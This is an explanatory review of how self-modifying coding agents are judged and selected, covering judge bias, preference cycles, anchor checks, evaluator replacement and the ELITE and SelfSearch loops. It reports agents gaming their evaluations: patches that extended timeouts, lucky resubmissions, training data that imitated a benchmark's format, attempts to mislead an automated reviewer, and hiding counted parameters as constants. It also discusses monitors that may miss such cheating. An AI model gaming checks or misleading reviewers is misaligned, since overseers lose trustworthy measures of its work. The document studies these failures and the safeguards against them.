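A strong model may seem biased towards its own answers partly because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate bias from justified preference, and found that much of the preference matched real quality. Judges were most likely to favour their own wrong answers on questions they were bad at, and reasoning for longer before the verdict reduced this bias.

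A judge that can't solve a question may also approve a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by comparing judges' votes on their own answers with their votes on another model's. After this correction, only 51 percent of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant. Bansal and colleagues found no sign of self-preference when models predicted the results of their own and other models' proposals. The average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent range from −0.06 to 0.08.

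SIFT didn't test for self-preference, but its design limits the effect. One model writes all the modifications in a search, so a bias toward that model's code gives the judge no reason to favour one new agent over another. The judge could still overrate new agents compared with the starting agent, or favour those that show the shared style most strongly. The risk is greater in a loop where several models propose changes and one of them also judges. Builders can check for self-preference by having a judge from another model family repeat some of the comparisons. When *AgentLens* switched judges for two closely matched agents, the average verdict shifted by about 4 percent of the scoring range, and the winner stayed the same.

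### Cyclic preferences

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when the agents' true abilities are perfectly ordered. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare different models' answers to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0 percent of instructions when the three models were far apart in ability and on 8.5 percent when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21 and 23 percent in every case. Coin tosses would produce cycles 25 percent of the time, so the weaker judge was barely more consistent than chance. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that newer judges also form cycles when comparing long answers, at rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5.

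Order effects cause some of these cycles. Judging each pair in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles by 17 to 44 percent compared with placing the answers in random order. Some cycles remained even on instructions where swapping the answers changed none of the verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced order effects but produced more cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

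When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all instructions, no cycles between models remained. SIFT doesn't have this protection, because its judge compares the agents' code directly and gives one verdict per pair. The Bradley–Terry fit will produce a ranking even if the verdicts form cycles, but, as in RoboPhD, the ranking won't show them.

Fu and colleagues didn't measure cycles, although the record of comparisons makes it easy. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) recalls a test of a judge's consistency from the statisticians Kendall and Smith, which counts cycles of three. If each of n agents has met every other once and agent i has won w<sub>i</sub> times, the number of such cycles is

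$$\binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}$$

The formula works because every group of three that isn't a cycle contains exactly one agent that beats the other two. Eleven agents form 165 groups of three, and about 41 of them would be cycles if the judge picked winners at random. A count close to 41 would indicate that the ranking is mostly noise. A low count would show only that the judge is consistent, and it could still consistently prefer the wrong agents.

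### One rank for many skills

Cycles can also arise when a judge applies different standards in different comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains some apparently incoherent choices as a mixture of several orderings, each internally consistent. For example, a judge might compare A and B mainly on how they recover from errors, but B and C on how they search a large codebase.

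Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a single strength score can hide differences between tasks. A modification that helps an agent with long debugging tasks may make it worse at simple syntax repairs, and another may do the reverse. A single rank also applies to the whole agent, so it doesn't identify which features to keep. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* makes the same objection to benchmark scores.

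As one remedy, Fu and colleagues propose keeping a separate ranking for each skill, or asking the judge about one type of failure at a time. With five skills and ten opponents, GPT-5.4's judgements would cost $2.20 per new agent, still well below the $6.00 for a 50-task test. But the judge would have to predict performance on each skill separately, and builders would need enough test tasks for each skill to check whether it can.

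## What should be checked outside the tournament before a winner is adopted?

A tournament compares candidates from the same loop, whether the versions compete directly or judges compare them, so its results can show steady progress while the system gains little. Before adopting a winner, builders need to measure it against an anchor, meaning something the loop doesn't change.

### Why a chain of wins needs an anchor

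A log of promotions overstates the total gain because candidates win promotion partly by luck. Under AlphaGo Zero's rule, a candidate passes only with a measured lead of at least 35 Elo points over 400 games. Suppose ten successive promotions each really add 10 points. The log will show a gain of at least 350 points, but the true gain is 100. A 400-game match between the newest version and the first would measure the total gain directly, with a standard error of about 18 points. It could also reveal a cycle, which the log can't.

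The first version of the system serves as a frozen opponent and takes no extra work to build. It stops being useful once new versions beat it nearly every time. Before that happens, builders can add a stronger frozen opponent and play the current version against both, which puts old and new results on one scale. Frozen opponents from outside the self-modification loop are better than either.

For agents that do tasks, a held-out task set can serve as the outside check. It stops being one when builders use it to choose among candidates, because selection then biases the winner's score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, kept another test in reserve for this reason. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that correct ten faults in smaller language models, such as deception and sycophancy. A leaderboard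 ranked the methods on three to five benchmarks per fault. From the leading methods, the researchers picked the one with the best score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They then ran Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, and did not use its results to select methods. Models trained with the chosen methods behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison.

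Builders can use human grades and objective results, such as whether a program passes its tests, to check both the judge and the agent. They can measure how often the judge agrees with these grades and results before relying on it for tasks that have neither.

### The Infinity Machine's promotion rule

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent whose promotion rule combines several such checks. The agent looks for better solutions to problems that a program can check, such as smaller quantum circuits. It can edit its own prompts, tools, notes and procedures, but it can't write to the "kernel", which holds the scoring programs, hidden tasks and budget. A candidate must meet these conditions:

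- The edit changes at most 12 files and leaves the kernel's files identical to the byte.
- The candidate's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by no more than 0.03 on either the held-in tasks or the held-out tasks.
- It costs at most 1.5 times as much to run as the incumbent.
- If its score rises by more than 0.3, a person reviews it before it takes effect.

The last condition may look odd, but a sudden huge gain is often a sign that something has gone wrong with the scoring.

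The rule doesn't require any gain, so small losses can accumulate if it compares each candidate only with the incumbent. Ten promotions that each lower the score by 0.02 would lower it by 0.2 in total, and five that each multiply the running cost by 1.5 would raise it to 7.6 times the original. Comparing every candidate with the first version as well would prevent this.

So far, the rule has been applied to only one candidate that the system derived from its own experience. The candidate added four pieces of advice from the notes of earlier runs, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. It scored 0.944 on the held-in tasks, compared with 0.927 for the incumbent, and both scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks. The program rejected it because its cost was 2.02 times the incumbent's. The incumbent already solved all the held-out tasks, so they could have revealed harm but not a gain.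 Ganesan writes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. One rejection based on cost is also weak evidence of how well the rule separates good changes from bad ones.

Anchors can be faulty too. In one of the system's later runs, an agent chose a problem and wrote the scoring program for it. The problem was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent accidentally reversed the scale, so that 186 comparisons scored 1 and 175 scored 0. A record-breaking solution with 179 would have scored 0.36, less than the record's 0.45. Other agents audited the scoring program and independently checked the final solution, but nobody noticed the reversal during the run. The reversal did no damage because the search never found a solution with 179. Ganesan recommends taking solutions that are already known and testing whether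 the better ones get higher scores.

### Candidates that change the test

A candidate can also win by making the test easier. Fu and colleagues report that in SIFT's Polyglot searches, the model that diagnosed failures occasionally suggested patches that extended timeouts or allowed more retries. The incumbent might have gained just as much from the extra time or attempts. SIFT restricts which files an agent can edit and rejects patches that touch the evaluation code. No such patch reached the final experiments, though Fu and colleagues don't report how many they blocked.

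Chen and colleagues used a monitoring program, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, to count other kinds of cheating. It found them in 39 of 1,601 research runs, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of those runs, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten runs involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the automated reviewer that approved methods. Some runs fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the 39 became a reported result.

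None of these agents altered the test itself. Resubmitting exploits selection bias, since the best of five runs of the same method scores on average 1.16 standard errors above the method's true score. Averaging all runs of an unchanged method removes the incentive to resubmit. The count of cheating cases may be too low, because the monitor can miss some. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, since the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

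Candidates can also exploit a loose scoring rule without altering it. Ganesan observed this four times. In one task, agents tried to build the smallest neural network that adds ten-digit numbers, with the score based on the number of parameters. One agent cut the number of counted parameters from five to one by writing the other four into the program as constants. The agents disclosed this loophole when asked about risks for reviewers.

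The general safeguard is to keep scoring code, time limits and hidden tasks where candidates can't write to them, and run the incumbent and the candidate under the same limits. These measures don't fix a loose scoring rule, so Ganesan also recommends testing the scorer on known good and deliberately bad solutions before the search begins.

### The best agent and the best parent

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) treats choosing a version to adopt and choosing one to edit next as separate decisions. According to Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, an agent's own success rate is a poor predictor of what its descendants achieve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses parents by the success rate of the whole lineage:

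$$\text{CMP}(a) = \frac{S_a^C}{S_a^C + F_a^C}$$

S and F are the total numbers of successes and failures by agent a and all its descendants. CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, where a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A has solved 60 of 100 tasks, and its three children have solved 48, 50 and 52 of 100. Together, A and its children form a lineage with a success rate of 52.5 percent. Agent B has solved 50 tasks, but its children have solved 58, 60 and 62, which gives its lineage 57.5 percent. B is the better parent by this measure, although A would beat it in a contest on the same tasks. The program draws a random value for each lineage from the range its record makes plausible and picks the lineage with the highest draw, so lineages with few results still get a chance even if their success rate isn't the highest.

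Whether this rule improves final performance is uncertain. Fu and colleagues list the Darwin Gödel Machine at 27.1 percent on Polyglot and the Huxley-Gödel Machine at 30.5 percent, both with the same coding model. The gap is seven or eight tasks out of 225, less than one standard error, and the two systems also allocate their tests differently.

### Evaluators that change during the search

The Red Queen Gödel Machine builds on this search but lets the evaluators change too. Each version in its archive contains agents that do tasks and evaluators that grade their work, for instance a coder and a code reviewer, and the system can edit both. If evaluators could change at any time, a rising score could mean a better coder or a more lenient reviewer. Iacob and colleagues therefore divide the search into epochs:

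1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents that depend on it.
2. Meanwhile, the program tests new evaluators on a fixed set of labelled examples, such as code changes with known decisions to accept or reject them.
3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best record on these labels takes over. The old one stays if there is a tie.
4. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. Other results remain, such as whether code passed its tests.

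The "best record" is a cautious estimate of accuracy. For an evaluator with S correct verdicts and F wrong ones, it is

$$\text{BB}_\epsilon = \text{Quantile}_\epsilon\left[\text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)\right]$$

With ε at 5 percent, the program scores each evaluator as if its true accuracy were near the low end of what its results allow. An evaluator right on 9 of 10 examples gets 0.64, while one right on 80 of 100 gets 0.73. This makes it harder for an evaluator to take over through a short lucky streak.

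Step 4 prevents the search from mixing two standards. Suppose a lenient reviewer has accepted 30 of a writer's 40 papers, and its stricter replacement accepts 4 of the next 10. Pooling the results would give an acceptance rate of 68 percent, though the writer's rate under the current standard is 40 percent. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the archive's rankings before and after a reviewer was replaced correlated at 0.90 or more. When they erased the old scores, the correlation settled well below 1, so the new standard had more influence on the search.

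Regrading the whole archive after each replacement would take a lot of compute, so the program regrades an old version only when the search returns to it, and uses saved outputs where it can. The epochs also grow longer, and if each one ends after twice as many evaluations as the one before, all the regrading takes at most twice the search's total number of evaluations.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the best coder from this search solved 82.1 percent of the held-out tasks, and the best coder from a comparable search with fixed evaluators solved 75.0 percent. Both ran on GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. With a simple standard harness, the same model at the same effort solved 68.8 percent. At medium effort, the two coders solved 85.7 and 78.6 percent, respectively, and at high effort 85.7 and 82.1 percent.

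The experiment is weak evidence that changing the evaluator produced a better coder. All six scores for the evolved coders are whole multiples of 1/28, which suggests 28 held-out tasks and would make the lead at low effort 23 tasks to 21. Even with 112 tasks, the same percentage lead would be only about 1.3 standard errors. The results at higher effort come from the same two coders, so they don't show whether another pair of searches would end the same way.

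### Testing a reviewer for self-preference

Iacob and colleagues also applied the method to scientific papers, anchoring the reviewers to human decisions to accept or reject real papers. The search with fixed evaluators produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To counter this, the Red Queen search collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them as well as for agreeing with the human decisions.

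The resulting reviewer accepted 32 percent of the papers in the labelled set and 29 to 31 percent of the papers by the search's own writers. Its accuracy on the human decisions was 80 percent, lower than the more lenient reviewer's.

Similar acceptance rates are fair only if the two sets of papers are equally good, and no human reviewed the AI-written ones. Some of those papers may have deserved acceptance, but the search rewarded reviewers for rejecting all of them. The new reviewer was also strict with human-written papers, accepting 32 percent when the true share was 50 percent. The test corrected a visible imbalance, but it can't show the right acceptance rate without human grades for the AI-written papers.

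### Why the writers have no overall ranking

There is no benchmark for writing papers, so a writer's score during the search is the share of its papers that the current reviewer accepts. That share depends heavily on the reviewer. One reviewer accepted 1 percent of the papers by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search, while another accepted 64 percent. A writer that scores 40 percent under a strict reviewer may be better than one that scored 60 percent under an earlier, more lenient reviewer. The search can therefore identify the best writer in each epoch, but not in the whole run. Coders can be compared across epochs because their tests stay the same.

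After the search, Iacob and colleagues had a fixed panel of four reviewers grade the writers' papers. At a similar search cost, the panel accepted 38.8 percent of papers by the Red Queen writer and 21.8 percent of those by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. One reviewer came from the same search as the Red Queen writer, but leaving it out gives a similar gap, 42.0 against 25.7 percent. All four reviewers are language models, so the Red Queen writer may partly have learned what such models tend to accept.

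The make-up of the grading panel mattered more for mathematical proofs. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed pipeline. Without the grader from the prover's own search, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, respectively. The standard errors are about 0.4 points, so neither comparison shows a real difference. Even so, a grader that guided the search shouldn't help decide whether the search succeeded.

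### ELITE

Some researchers argue that a self-modification loop can search without task scores, which avoids their cost and overfitting to the tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* tests this idea with ELITE, the loop mentioned at the start that doesn't rank candidates.

In each generation, the agent proposes seven improvements to its code and implements each one in a separate copy of the parent. The program discards versions that don't compile or that lack required functions. A language model classifies the features of the remaining versions as complementary, overlapping or conflicting. It then writes a new version with a compatible set of features, which replaces the parent if it passes basic tests of its tool calls and main procedure.

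The experiments compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines. All three started from the same agent, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and ran three searches each. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines used 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, and the same tasks served as the final test. No search used the Verified or Polyglot tasks.

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts per search | Hours | Cost |
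|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

The two systems that selected on SWE-bench Pro gained 27 to 28 percentage points there and almost nothing on the other benchmarks. Builders who looked only at the Pro scores would have adopted these agents without knowing that. ELITE did better than both on Verified and Polyglot, which no search had used. The single-run scores suggest about 50 tasks in each, so its lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is about four tasks on Verified and two on Polyglot. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again came last of the three on Pro and first on the other two.

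A variant of ELITE tested its seven candidates on 30 Pro tasks and kept the best one, which scored 91.7 percent on Pro but only 70.0 percent on Verified and 62.0 percent on Polyglot. The winner did better on the benchmark used to select it than on the other two, though this result comes from one search.

Without ELITE's basic checks, the average Pro score after three searches was 59.4 percent, slightly below the starting agent's. But the checks show only that a version runs. In one search, the researchers later tested the seven candidates from the first successful generation. Six solved between 76.7 and 83.3 percent of the tasks, but the seventh solved 3.3 percent despite passing the first set of checks. The combined version solved 81.7 percent. Performance rose from 60.0 to 86.7 percent over the whole search, but two of the five accepted updates lowered it. ELITE cannot detect such drops,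 so builders still need to compare its final agent with the original on real tasks before adopting it.

### SelfSearch

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) also leaves out task scores, but its agent learns from editing itself. Each editing session produces a new version of the agent and a record of its reasoning, actions, errors and code changes. The new version reads recent records, looks for a weakness and makes the next edit. For example, one agent had trouble reading long records, so it built a search tool with a limit on output length. It later used the tool to find related code in programming tasks.

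Two lineages run side by side for ten generations and read each other's records. One looks for missing abilities, and the other aims to improve how the agent replans after a failure. With GPT models, the first lineage's final agent solved 55.1 percent of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the second's solved 44.9 percent, and the original agent solved 43.8 percent. With DeepSeek models, the scores were 73.0, 71.9 and 65.2 percent, respectively.

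Yang and colleagues also ran two searches that did use task scores. With DeepSeek, these cost $8.59 and $7.90, while SelfSearch cost $4.03 for both lineages. On each of two SWE-bench test sets, the better SelfSearch agent matched or beat the agents from both other searches. But those searches selected their final agents by scores on only ten tasks. For an agent that solves 80 percent of tasks, such a score has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so their selection was very noisy, and the comparison doesn't show how SelfSearch would do against a search with a good test.

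Two of the final agents' results in this comparison were one task lower than the original agent's. Which lineage did better also depended on the benchmark. A builder has to test the final agents to know which to adopt, or whether to adopt either. Yang and colleagues accept this and describe evaluation and selection as separate costs.

Those costs can exceed the cost of the search. At the reported prices, running the original and both final DeepSeek agents once on Terminal-Bench costs about $7.25. Builders pay this once per search instead of once per candidate, and the tasks have not influenced any edits. But if they use the results to choose between the two lineages, they need fresh tasks to measure how much the chosen agent has improved.
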